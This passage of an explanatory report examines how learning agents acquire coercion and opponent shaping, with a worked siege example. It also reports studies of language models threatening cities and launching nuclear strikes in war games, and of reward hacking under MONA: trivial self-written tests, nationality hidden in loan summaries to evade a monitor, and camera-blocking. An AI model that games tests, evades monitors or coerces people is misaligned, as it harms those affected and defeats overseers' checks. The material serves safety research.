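The same researchers varied how many of the opponent's learning steps a LOLA agent anticipates. With a few steps, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated. With 20 steps, both scored badly because each was trying to extort the other. The longer horizon did make LOLA better at extorting naive learners. When the researchers froze one of the 20-step policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner successfully. With more steps, the imagined opponent moves further from the real one and becomes easier to extort. The researchers restored cooperation by adding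 a term for the opponent as it actually was.

### A victim that learns from many games at once

M-FOS had an easy task in the prisoner's dilemma, because Lu and colleagues calculated each episode's return exactly and the victim learned from that figure. Most reinforcement learners learn from noisy samples, so they play a batch of games at once and average what they learn, which makes them harder to shape. If the victim averages over 16 games, the coercer's actions in any one game have only about a sixteenth as much effect on what the victim learns.

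Meulemans and colleagues designed a training rule for this situation, called COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). The agent and its victim play B games in parallel for M episodes. After each episode, the victim updates its policy once, using all B games, and every game restarts against the updated victim. The rule trains the agent to maximise its total reward over all M episodes, averaged over the B games.

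A policy gradient method raises or lowers the probability of each action according to the reward that came after it. The rule follows from this in four steps.

1. Because the objective is an average over games, the credit for an action is 1/B times all the reward that follows it, in every game.

2. Until the current episode ends, the victim's policy stays fixed, so an action in one game cannot affect the other games. On average their rewards in this episode add only noise, and the rule can leave them out. What remains from the current episode is 1/B times the later reward in the same game.

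3. Once the victim has updated, the action may have changed how it plays everywhere. Reward from later episodes therefore counts in all B games, again multiplied by 1/B.

4. The agent adds up the resulting adjustments for every action in every game. It does not average them, because the 1/B is already in the credit.

The credit for one action is therefore

(1/B) × (later reward in the same game, this episode) + (1/B) × (reward in all B games, all later episodes)

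An action's immediate loss and its influence on the victim shrink at the same rate as the batch of B games grows. The loss occurs in only one of the games, while the influence is about 1/B as strong but reaches all of them. When the agent adds up the adjustments from all B games, these small influences combine into one that doesn't vanish.

The M-FOS rule, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed it from its published code, lacks the first 1/B, so it gives the current episode B times too much weight. Their formulas, appendix and measurements all show that M-FOS overweights the present, although one sentence in their paper could suggest that it overweights the future instead. The other obvious approach treats each game separately and credits an action only with later reward in its own game. This misses the action's influence on the other games and has a similar bias.

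Suppose a besieging agent fights 16 wars at once against copies of the same commander, who updates his policy after all of them are over. Each blockade lowers the agent's reward by 10. If the agent blockaded in all 16 wars, the commander would later concede more readily, raising the agent's reward by 50 per war. Each blockade contributes a sixteenth of that increase, or about 3.1 per war.

| Training rule | Immediate cost | Later gain | Credit for one blockade |
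|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −0.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| M-FOS | −10 | 3.1 | −6.9 |
| Each war separately | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The COALA-PG credit summed over the 16 wars is 40, which equals the net gain per war from the full set of blockades (50 minus 10). Under either of the other two rules, the agent would learn to leave the towns alone, because blockading would earn positive credit only if the later gain were more than 16 times the initial loss. With this kind of victim, a mistake in the training rule can prevent the agent from learning coercion even when the horizon is long enough and coercion is profitable.

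### The same network under two rules

Meulemans and colleagues tested the rules on the same recurrent network, which could remember everything since the start of the meta-episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, an episode lasted 10 rounds, a meta-episode lasted 20 episodes, and the victim learned from 16 games at a time. The agents did not discount future rewards.

The agent trained with COALA-PG shaped its victims, getting them to cooperate early in the meta-episode and exploiting them towards the end. This timing resembles that of the ticket sellers, which undercut each other shortly before departure. The agent trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning, never shaped its victims and earned less. Training that treated each game separately gave the same result.

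The rules also affected how agents treated each other. In a group where three quarters of the opponents were naive, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, without being told which kind they faced. With the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting. But when the researchers trained a COALA-PG agent together with an M-FOS agent, the COALA-PG agent shaped the other into cooperating, and both averaged about 0.85, where mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0.

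The M-FOS rule can still work. Lu and colleagues used it in the Coin Game, where their agent heavily exploited its opponent. The bias matters most when shaping requires an immediate sacrifice, as a siege does.

Training took a lot of data because an agent has to see many victims learn. With the paper's settings, it used about 1.2 billion rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. That is practical in a fast simulator, but not for an agent learning from real opponents.

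### Shared work in CleanUp-lite

The researchers also tried COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a game where cooperation takes many steps. Two players share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. A player earns 1 for each apple it picks. Apples grow more slowly as the river fills with dirt, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean, but each player has an incentive to leave that to the other. A player can also zap the other from up to two squares away, which usually freezes the target for five steps.

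Each episode lasted 64 steps, and each meta-episode lasted 100 episodes, or 6,400 steps, again with no discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, a reward ten episodes later would have kept less than 0.2 per cent of its weight, so the agent would have had almost no incentive to influence what its victim learned.

Agents trained with COALA-PG earned more against naive learners than those trained with the M-FOS rule or with each game treated separately. Their victims zapped them less and did more of the cleaning than the agents did, although the two players split the work more evenly than under the other rules. The river was also cleaner and there were more apples.

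The victims earned less than the COALA-PG agents that extorted them, but on average they still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, M-FOS left its victim with less than permanent mutual defection would have given it. An agent has some reason to leave its victim better off if it wants the victim to keep working or cooperating, but it may have none if, like a besieger, it wants only a withdrawal.

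It isn't clear how much of this was coercion. The agents could have zapped victims to punish them for not cleaning, or influenced them by cleaning at certain times or leaving apples for them. Meulemans and colleagues measured how often players zapped each other, which doesn't show whether the zaps were punishments. One could test this as the pricing researchers did, by forcing a trained victim to stop cleaning and seeing whether the agent zaps it more.

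How quickly the victim learns also matters. If it needs longer to learn than the meta-episode lasts, its concessions come too late to reward the agent, just as a withdrawal after the reset does in a single siege. When the researchers put several COALA-PG agents in a group with naive learners, a meta-episode lasted only five episodes. They started each naive learner as a copy of one of the trained agents, since one starting from scratch might need far too many episodes to become competent.

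### Responding to past losses

Advantage Alignment, a more recent method, shapes opponents without playing out a long series of their learning steps. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, designed it to find outcomes that benefit both sides. They proved that earlier opponent-shaping methods do the same thing implicitly. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for any number of players. It replaces the agent's ordinary advantage (how much better an action is than the agent's average) with

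A*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Σⱼ [γAᵢ(t−1) + γ²Aᵢ(t−2) + …] · Aⱼ(t)

Here Aᵢ(t) is the agent's own advantage at step t, Aⱼ(t) is another player's, and β sets how strongly the agent tries to shape the others. The term in square brackets is a discounted record of how well things have gone for the agent so far. Training reinforces actions that help the other player when this record is positive and actions that hurt them when it is negative. An opponent that learns from its own rewards then has a reason to treat the agent well.

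In a siege, a garrison's refusal might give the besieger an advantage of −10. Five steps later, the besieger could turn back a convoy, which would make the besieger lose 1 and the garrison lose 2. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the extra term is about +19, so training would reinforce the blockade despite the besieger's loss. If 200 steps had passed since the refusal, the extra term would be about 2.7, still enough to outweigh the loss. After 300 steps, it would be just under 1, which is too small to offset the loss.

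Once the victim concedes, COALA-PG credits the concession to the agent's earlier acts, so its horizon must extend past the victim's learning. Advantage Alignment instead uses what has already happened to the agent and assumes that the opponent will respond to reward and punishment. It can therefore reinforce a punishment before any concession has followed, which removes much of the difficulty of learning from a distant payoff. Its discount factor limits how long after a refusal the agent still has an incentive to punish it.

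Duque and colleagues report strong cooperation and resistance to exploitation in several social dilemmas, and an agent needs both parts of the formula to punish defection. But the formula multiplies the same record by every other player's advantage, regardless of who caused the agent's losses. If a designer modelled the townspeople as separate players, a besieger that could remember the garrison's refusal would also get credit for hurting them, even if the garrison cared nothing about them and their suffering could never lead to a withdrawal.

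## Opponents that adapt within one episode

M-FOS and COALA-PG needed a meta-episode because their victims learned only between episodes, but some opponents adapt within one. A commander may notice halfway through a war that the towns he surrenders early suffer less, and an artificial agent that remembers the game so far can change its play while its network's weights stay fixed. If the victim starts conceding before the episode ends, the concession counts towards the coercer's ordinary single-episode return.

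In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that an agent could learn by ordinary reinforcement learning to extort an opponent that adapts within one episode. When two such extorters were paired, they pushed each other towards cooperation.

### A victim that learns during play

Each game in the experiment is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. The learning agents are recurrent networks that take in the whole game so far. They also face much simpler opponents, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

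Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against these fixed opponents, with a new one in each game. The agent had to work out each opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. After training, it settled on the best reply to an opponent within a single game. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the agent learns from what it has just observed while its weights stay the same.

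They then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted during each game, but it started every game with the same behavior. The second agent learned to extort it without a meta-episode or a model of how its opponent learned.

The first agent is easy to extort because it is skilled at finding the best reply to a strategy it treats as fixed, and the best reply to an extortionate strategy is to cooperate. It is also vulnerable because it had never met an extorter in training and could not carry lessons from one game to the next.

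The result held for two training methods, though not equally well. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that treats other players as part of the environment. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which Weis and colleagues introduced, trains a network to predict how games continue. It simulates the next 15 rounds after each possible move and shifts the agent towards the moves that turn out better. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 a round and the A2C extorter about 1.25. Only the A2C agent earned more than the 1 a round that each player would have received from steady mutual cooperation. But its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues think it had found a complex way to exploit that particular victim, so the PPI agent is the clearer example of extortion despite its lower score.

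### Why one episode is enough

The victim's extra cooperation comes a few rounds after the pressure that caused it, well before the reset. The A2C agents had a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 rounds, the length of the game. If a victim took 20 rounds to start cooperating, the first reward from its cooperation would keep 82 per cent of its weight. The PPI agents looked only 15 rounds ahead, so some of the benefit must have arrived within that time.

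A concession within the episode can still come too late to matter. The commander in the earlier example held out through 20 sieges before he began to withdraw early. If all 100 of his sieges belonged to one long war, and each took 200 steps, his early withdrawals would begin about 4,000 steps after the first convoy turned back. At γ = 0.99, a reward that distant has practically no weight. The extorters succeeded because their victim adapted quickly and each punishment took only one round.

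### Two extorters and two failed variations

Weis and colleagues next let two trained extorters play each other and continue learning. During each game, each extorter pressured the other into cooperating more. Training then reinforced this cooperation, as it had for the extorters that Meulemans and colleagues trained. The PPI pairs ended up cooperating. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection.

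In the main experiment, the agents learned everything at once. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy, again without labels identifying the type of opponent. Both training methods led to cooperation between learning agents. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on.

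Two variations ended in mutual defection:

- The agents learned at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner.
- The agents trained only against another learner, without the fixed strategies.

In both cases the agents had no reason to become good at adapting during a game. An agent that knows its opponent's strategy in advance can choose its reply before the first round, so pressure during the game has little effect on it. An opponent that adapts during the game can therefore be easier to coerce, and it gives the coercing agent much more to learn from than one that has already decided how to respond to every kind of pressure.

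The cooperative ending depends on each player being able to punish the other. Two armies can do this if each can blockade the other's towns, though civilians may go hungry while the armies learn. The inhabitants of a single besieged town cannot punish the besieger because they have nothing to withhold.

### Language models as opponent shapers

Weis and colleagues used small networks, but they point out that large pretrained models also adapt in context. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to shape each other, though the models being shaped learned between episodes, as in M-FOS.

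Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters, and each answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D". A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds each. The victim was a naive learner that updated its weights after every episode. The shaper updated only after the trial, to maximise its undiscounted reward over all 100 rounds. The shaper's prompt gave the last round's moves and a count of each outcome so far in the trial, which let it follow the victim's learning indirectly.

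The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Press and Dyson's form of extortion could earn at most 3.67, because it must leave the victim at least 1. The shaper earned more by leaving its victim with almost nothing. During training, it first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. By the end, the opponent was cooperating with a player that nearly always defected, possibly because a learner that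 almost never defects has few chances to discover that defecting would earn it more.

That final state is more exploitation than coercion, since cooperating doesn't spare the victim any harm. Chicken is a better example of a threat. A crash gives each driver a payoff of -5, and the shaper learned early to go straight, so the opponent's best reply was to swerve. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, the same training method helped the opponent as much as the shaper.

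Garcia Segura and colleagues also checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still earned 1. In Chicken, the better-informed player seemed to gain, earning 2.60 against 1.38. But the advantage reversed when the researchers changed the tokens that stood for the opponent's moves, which changed how often the opponent swerved at the start. The shaper still won with the changed tokens.

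The study covers one small model and games with two possible moves, and the players could not talk. It shows that reward can teach a language model to shape a learner across 100 rounds. A model that could state a threat might shape the learner more easily, or might face opponents that argue back.

### Threats that come from training text

Language models are trained on text about sieges, ultimatums and sanctions, so they can issue a threat in their first game without having to discover coercion by chance. Crisis simulations test this knowledge, because the models in them usually play from a prompt, with no training on the game.

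Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, added any conditional threats, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each model was shown its opponent's recent announcements and actions, so it could adapt during a game.

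The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, a raw success rate of 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats but often failed to act on them, and its opponents learned to give its announcements less weight.

No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The most accommodating choice any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all actions. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The prompts probably contributed too, since one scenario included a warning that the leaders' allies would defect if they backed down.

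The rules also discouraged yielding. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who responded to a threat by de-escalating could immediately lose territory. The victim that Weis and colleagues trained adapted by giving in because this earned it more reward, but a player that adapts equally well under Payne's rules may learn to escalate.

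Since territory changed hands immediately, the attacker did not need a concession either. This was clearest at the deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a fixed last turn. In one, a contest for mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, it was behind when that turn began, launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. A strike on the last turn cannot influence what the opponent does later. In Schelling's terms it was brute force, and an agent trained on these rules could learn it from immediate rewards. (Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from the rest of the story.)

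Some of the threats were aimed at civilians. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level described as targeting major cities and demanding surrender in 64 per cent of its games, but never escalated to full strategic war. Gemini threatened to destroy population centres unless its opponent stopped all operations. GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets even when it escalated furthest. Territory decided the games, so the simulation gives no evidence about whether endangering civilians in particular made an opponent yield.

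Prompt wording alone can bring out or suppress this knowledge. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play six parties to the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation almost back to its usual level. Knowing about coercion does not make a model good at it. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that coercion was harder to elicit from prompted models than deception, and that its effects were less consistent.

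### Telling prior knowledge from learning

Payne attributes the models' strategic skills mainly to their training on human writing, including the literature on strategy. Playing his games did not update the models' weights, so a threat that failed did not make a model less likely to threaten in the next game. By contrast, the shaper's result in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment came from the way it was trained with reward, since an identical model trained as a naive learner ended in mutual defection.

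Reward can also build on knowledge a model already has. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain progressed from naive offers to sophisticated persuasion and earned more than twice the reward of much larger models. A similar agent might learn to threaten if threats brought better deals.

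Designers could separate the two sources in a siege by first counting how often a model orders blockades before any training. They could then train one copy against garrisons that leave when the town starves and another against garrisons that ignore hunger. If both copies ordered blockades equally often afterwards, the behaviour would come from the model's existing knowledge or from something else in the reward. A difference between them would show what the model had learned from the coercive payoff.

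### A war in a dozen decisions

A language model can also shorten the delay before the concession by making fewer decisions. In Payne's game, the model chose comprehensive sanctions and financial isolation in a single turn, and the simulator settled the result in the same turn. In a real dispute, that policy might take months to have an effect. The open-ended games lasted 21.6 turns on average, and those with deadlines lasted 11.1.

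Suppose a model commands an army by giving one order a week. The 71 days of bombing before Milosevic accepted NATO's terms would take about ten decisions, and the 166 days of Linebacker I about 24. If the ratio of penalty to reward were the same as in the siege, and γ were 0.99 per order, a concession would be worth pursuing if it were at most 160 weeks away. That is just over three years, but less than the 191 weeks of Rolling Thunder. An order to besiege works like an option, except that the model has already learned what the words mean.

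The calculation changes if the training method counts each token as a step. Ten orders of 500 tokens each would put 5,000 steps between the first order and the withdrawal, so a discount factor of 0.99 per token would leave the concession with practically no weight. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1. A reward at the end then keeps its full value however long the answer was, so discounting is not a barrier for agents trained this way.

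Some methods for agents do discount, usually once per turn. With γ = 0.95 per turn and one order a week, the siege would remain worthwhile if the garrison left within 31 turns, or about seven months. Designers have reasons both to use discounting and to avoid it. In *GEM* (2025), lower discount factors pushed a model learning to guess a number between 1 and 50 towards binary search, which needs the fewest turns. But when *ProCredit* (2026) raised γ from 0.95 to 1 on longer tasks, scores rose by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Developers who want capable agents may therefore remove discounting for reasons unrelated to coercion.

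### How the final score reaches the first order

In its simplest form, GRPO gives every token in a run that run's score minus the average score for a group of runs at the same task. Suppose a model plays the siege eight times without discounting. It blockades the town in four runs, losing 10 points each time, and two of those blockades earn the 100 points for a withdrawal. In the other four runs it leaves the roads open and scores 0, so the average across all eight runs is 20.

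| Run | Score | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade, garrison leaves (2 runs) | 90 | +70 |
| Blockade, garrison stays (2 runs) | −10 | −30 |
| Roads left open (4 runs) | 0 | −20 |

Blockading the town to starve it gets an average credit of +20 and restraint gets −20, so training makes the model more likely to blockade. The order to begin the blockade gets the same credit whether the withdrawal comes 2 or 200 turns later.

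Irrelevant orders in a successful siege also get +70, which adds noise. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a success-or-failure reward, the signal about each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a one-turn task. The problem is much smaller in a war with a dozen orders than in one with hundreds.

GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every run gets the same score, so the model must sometimes try a blockade before training can reinforce it. Prior knowledge matters most here. If a model orders a blockade in one run out of ten, and half of its blockades succeed, about a third of its groups of eight will contain a success. If an agent chose at random among five actions for each convoy, only about one group in 2.4 million would contain a success.

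A model that never ordered a blockade would face the exploration barrier again. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness might prevent a model from ordering one. Payne suspects that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games, though he could not prove it from outside OpenAI. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its open-ended games. A training task with similar time pressure could therefore lead a model to its first harmful successes, and reward could then make them more frequent.

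## Short horizons as a safeguard

In the siege model, an agent with γ = 0.99 has no reason to begin starving the town, and one with γ = 0 would ignore even a withdrawal on the next step. A designer might therefore try to prevent coercion by deliberately lowering γ. But an agent with γ = 0 also has no reason to escort its own supply trucks or do anything else that is rewarded only later. A usable safeguard has to block delayed rewards for harm and still let the agent learn other tasks with delayed rewards.

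### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that tries to do this. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method is meant to stop reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want, when the hack takes more than one step. Instead of the whole return, MONA adjusts each action to raise only

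reward at this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is a score for how useful the action seems likely to be later. The overseer, which can be a person or a model, must give the score without seeing what the action led to. The researchers cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and train as usual.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) took two steps. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the second step's reward back to the first.

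In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a program and received a score for their correctness. It then wrote the program and earned reward for passing its own tests. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught it to write one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it had not seen.

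In the loan environment, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set the correct answers to match the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than this by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

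The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent used this hack in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

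That is a best case, because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath also tried approval from simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad runs. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

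### The siege under MONA

The besieger immediately loses 1 point each time it turns back a convoy. MONA reinforces turning a convoy back only if the overseer's approval is more than 1 point higher for that action than for letting the convoy through. The withdrawal at step 200 adds nothing to the credit for any convoy.

This safeguard protects the town best against coercion that nobody foresaw. If the garrison and the townspeople accidentally share one food store, an ordinary learner may discover that emptying it wins the town. An overseer who doesn't know the store is shared sees the agent wasting fuel on food trucks and has no reason to approve. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said in an interview by Filan (2025) that the early steps of a hack tend to look odd, so an overseer will usually rate them lower even without recognising the hack.

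A blockade, however, is a familiar siege tactic, so an overseer who wants the town may understand what the agent is doing. Suppose the overseer expects the agent to finish the blockade and knows that this gives an even chance of a withdrawal. Without discounting, the approval for turning back the first convoy is the expected prize of 50 minus 9 for the remaining convoys, or 41. The agent receives this approval immediately, so it doesn't need to complete a blockade by luck or trace a withdrawal back through 200 steps. With this overseer, MONA would teach coercion faster than ordinary training.

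Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval equals the true future value of each action under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. In an undiscounted siege with no separate penalty for harming civilians, that policy is to starve the town. The town's safety therefore depends on the overseer objecting to starvation, as well as on the agent's short horizon.

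The safeguard also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model decide from it and checking the result. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy. In the siege, suppose approval were based on how a frozen agent acting at random would finish the episode. The learning agent would then learn to turn back the last three convoys, as it did with RUDDER's forecasts. If the designers kept updating the frozen agent, the learning agent would learn the rest of the blockade too. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same researchers, warns against basing approval on prediction markets or other highly accurate forecasts for a similar reason.

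An overseer can also be wrong about the future. Filan raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an agent trained on approval is rewarded for actions whose consequences the overseer imagines to be good. An overseer who expects a surrender within a day, as at Rotterdam, might approve a siege that lasts for months. The agent could also earn approval by falsely reporting that a food convoy carries ammunition. MONA does not prevent deception that takes only one step, though Farquhar and colleagues argue that such deception is usually easier to catch.

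If the agent loses nothing by turning back food, and the overseer scores this the same as letting it through, training favours neither choice. Filan made the same point about the programming environment, where trivial tests can be correct. Lindner thought the model rating the tests had probably rated broader ones higher anyway. Designers of a war game could instruct the overseer to mark starvation down rather than rely on such luck.

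None of the three environments contains an adversary who can concede. The researchers did try a series of auctions in which two agents could have profited by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this under ordinary training but settled on competing. They also settled on competing under MONA, so the test was inconclusive.

### A short-sighted agent that invests

An older experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't always make the whole training process short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their results by changing the situations they will face later. In their simplest reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always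 cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, but an agent that ignores the next step should defect. Cooperating in this game harms no one, but like a blockade it accepts an immediate loss for a later gain.

A standard policy gradient method with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though each still had γ = 0 and the rewards had not changed.

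Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, if several steps pass between selections, a learner that cooperated early has time to benefit before its score counts. Second, a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better situation already. This second effect can favour cooperators even when selection follows every step.

The experiments tested each explanation separately. An outer loop produced cooperation when it maximised total reward over several steps, but not when it maximised reward over only one. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop can exploit only the correlation between one action and the next, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Those runs needed a contrived start, with a false memory of defection going badly, and without it Q-learning always defected.

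Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner inherits the results of its actions. A besieger that had turned back ten convoys would be in a different copy by the time the garrison left. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, though as much as 20 per cent remained with ten learners and selection at every step. Swapping also stopped the Q-learning failures.

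Swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where the choice of articles changed what readers liked and who kept visiting. Population-based training made the learners better at predicting clicks but also shifted readers' interests further, and swapping hardly affected this. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the service became so different that each called for different behaviour. Copies of a simulated war would probably diverge in the same way.

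### Selecting agents by their results

Developers often select agents by results without calling it training. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that designers choose to call an episode from the period over which training pushes a model to optimise, which can be longer. His example is a team that has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favours agents that can sacrifice earlier games to win the last one.

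Tuning the discount factor γ could remove the safeguard that a short horizon provides against sieges. Suppose a team trains agents with γ at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and keeps whichever captures the most towns. If only the agent with 0.999 learns to blockade, the team will pick it, even if nobody on the team has thought about sieges.

Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of an agent that developers save during training, can have a similar effect. Say that one of 20 checkpoints trained at γ = 0.99 happens to blockade the town in a tenth of its episodes and the others never do. A blockade is worth 40 points on average without discounting, so this checkpoint averages 4 points more per episode. Over 1,000 test episodes, the standard error of its average is about 0.6 if nothing else affects the score. The team would easily notice the advantage and might release that checkpoint.

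Retraining a model on its own successful runs applies stronger pressure. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that this is a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They had a four-billion-parameter model attempt 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, fine-tuned it on its valid solutions and repeated the process. After five rounds, it solved about three times as many problems in two domains and five times as many in the third. In a block-stacking domain, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

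Suppose a model blockades in 10 per cent of its runs. The garrison withdraws in 60 per cent of blockades and in 10 per cent of the other runs, and the developers keep only runs that end in withdrawal. Blockades then make up 40 per cent of the kept runs. If the model copies that proportion, and each round uses only the latest runs, blockades' share of the kept runs rises to 80 per cent after the second round and 96 per cent after the third. The original discount factor doesn't affect these figures, because a withdrawal at step 200 counts as much as one at step 20. The 10 points lost in a blockade don't matter either, unless the developers include them in their definition of success.

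Corrêa and colleagues warn that something similar can happen after release, when users publish the outputs they like and developers train the next model on them. Carlsmith expects most outer loops to apply much less pressure than gradient descent. That seems right when developers choose once among checkpoints, because they can only keep what training has already produced. Retraining is different because gradient descent updates the model in every round.

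Developers could discard successful runs in which the agent starved civilians, but they would first have to recognise the harm. Part of MONA's appeal is that it doesn't require the overseer to recognise it.

### What a short horizon costs

The best argument for a deliberately short horizon is that it can give distant rewards no weight, whereas a discount factor such as 0.99 only shrinks them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that optimises over a fixed number of steps and relies on the overseer's approval for anything later. With a limit of 150 steps, the withdrawal would get no weight unless that approval reflected it. Carlsmith also argues that training models towards long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire goals that reach beyond the episode.

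The limit is hard to set, though. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also led to more hacking. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without learning the hack. To choose a safe limit for the siege, designers would have to know the earliest that any garrison might surrender.

Short horizons also reduce what an agent can achieve. When the researchers removed the approval in Camera Dropbox, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. Even with approval, MONA is unlikely to discover strategies that the overseer can't see the point of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A company selling agents for long tasks would give up some of what its customers pay for. OpenAI lengthened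 its Dota agent's horizon because this won more games, and most frameworks for training language models don't discount at all. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They preferred better monitoring while people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

A short horizon does not prevent harm that is rewarded immediately. The agent that earns points for each bridge it destroys will still cut off the town's food, and a model does not need to plan ahead to order a nuclear strike that wins territory on the last turn. The length of a step also matters, because if a whole siege counts as one step, even the shortest horizon includes the withdrawal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage in any one of them.

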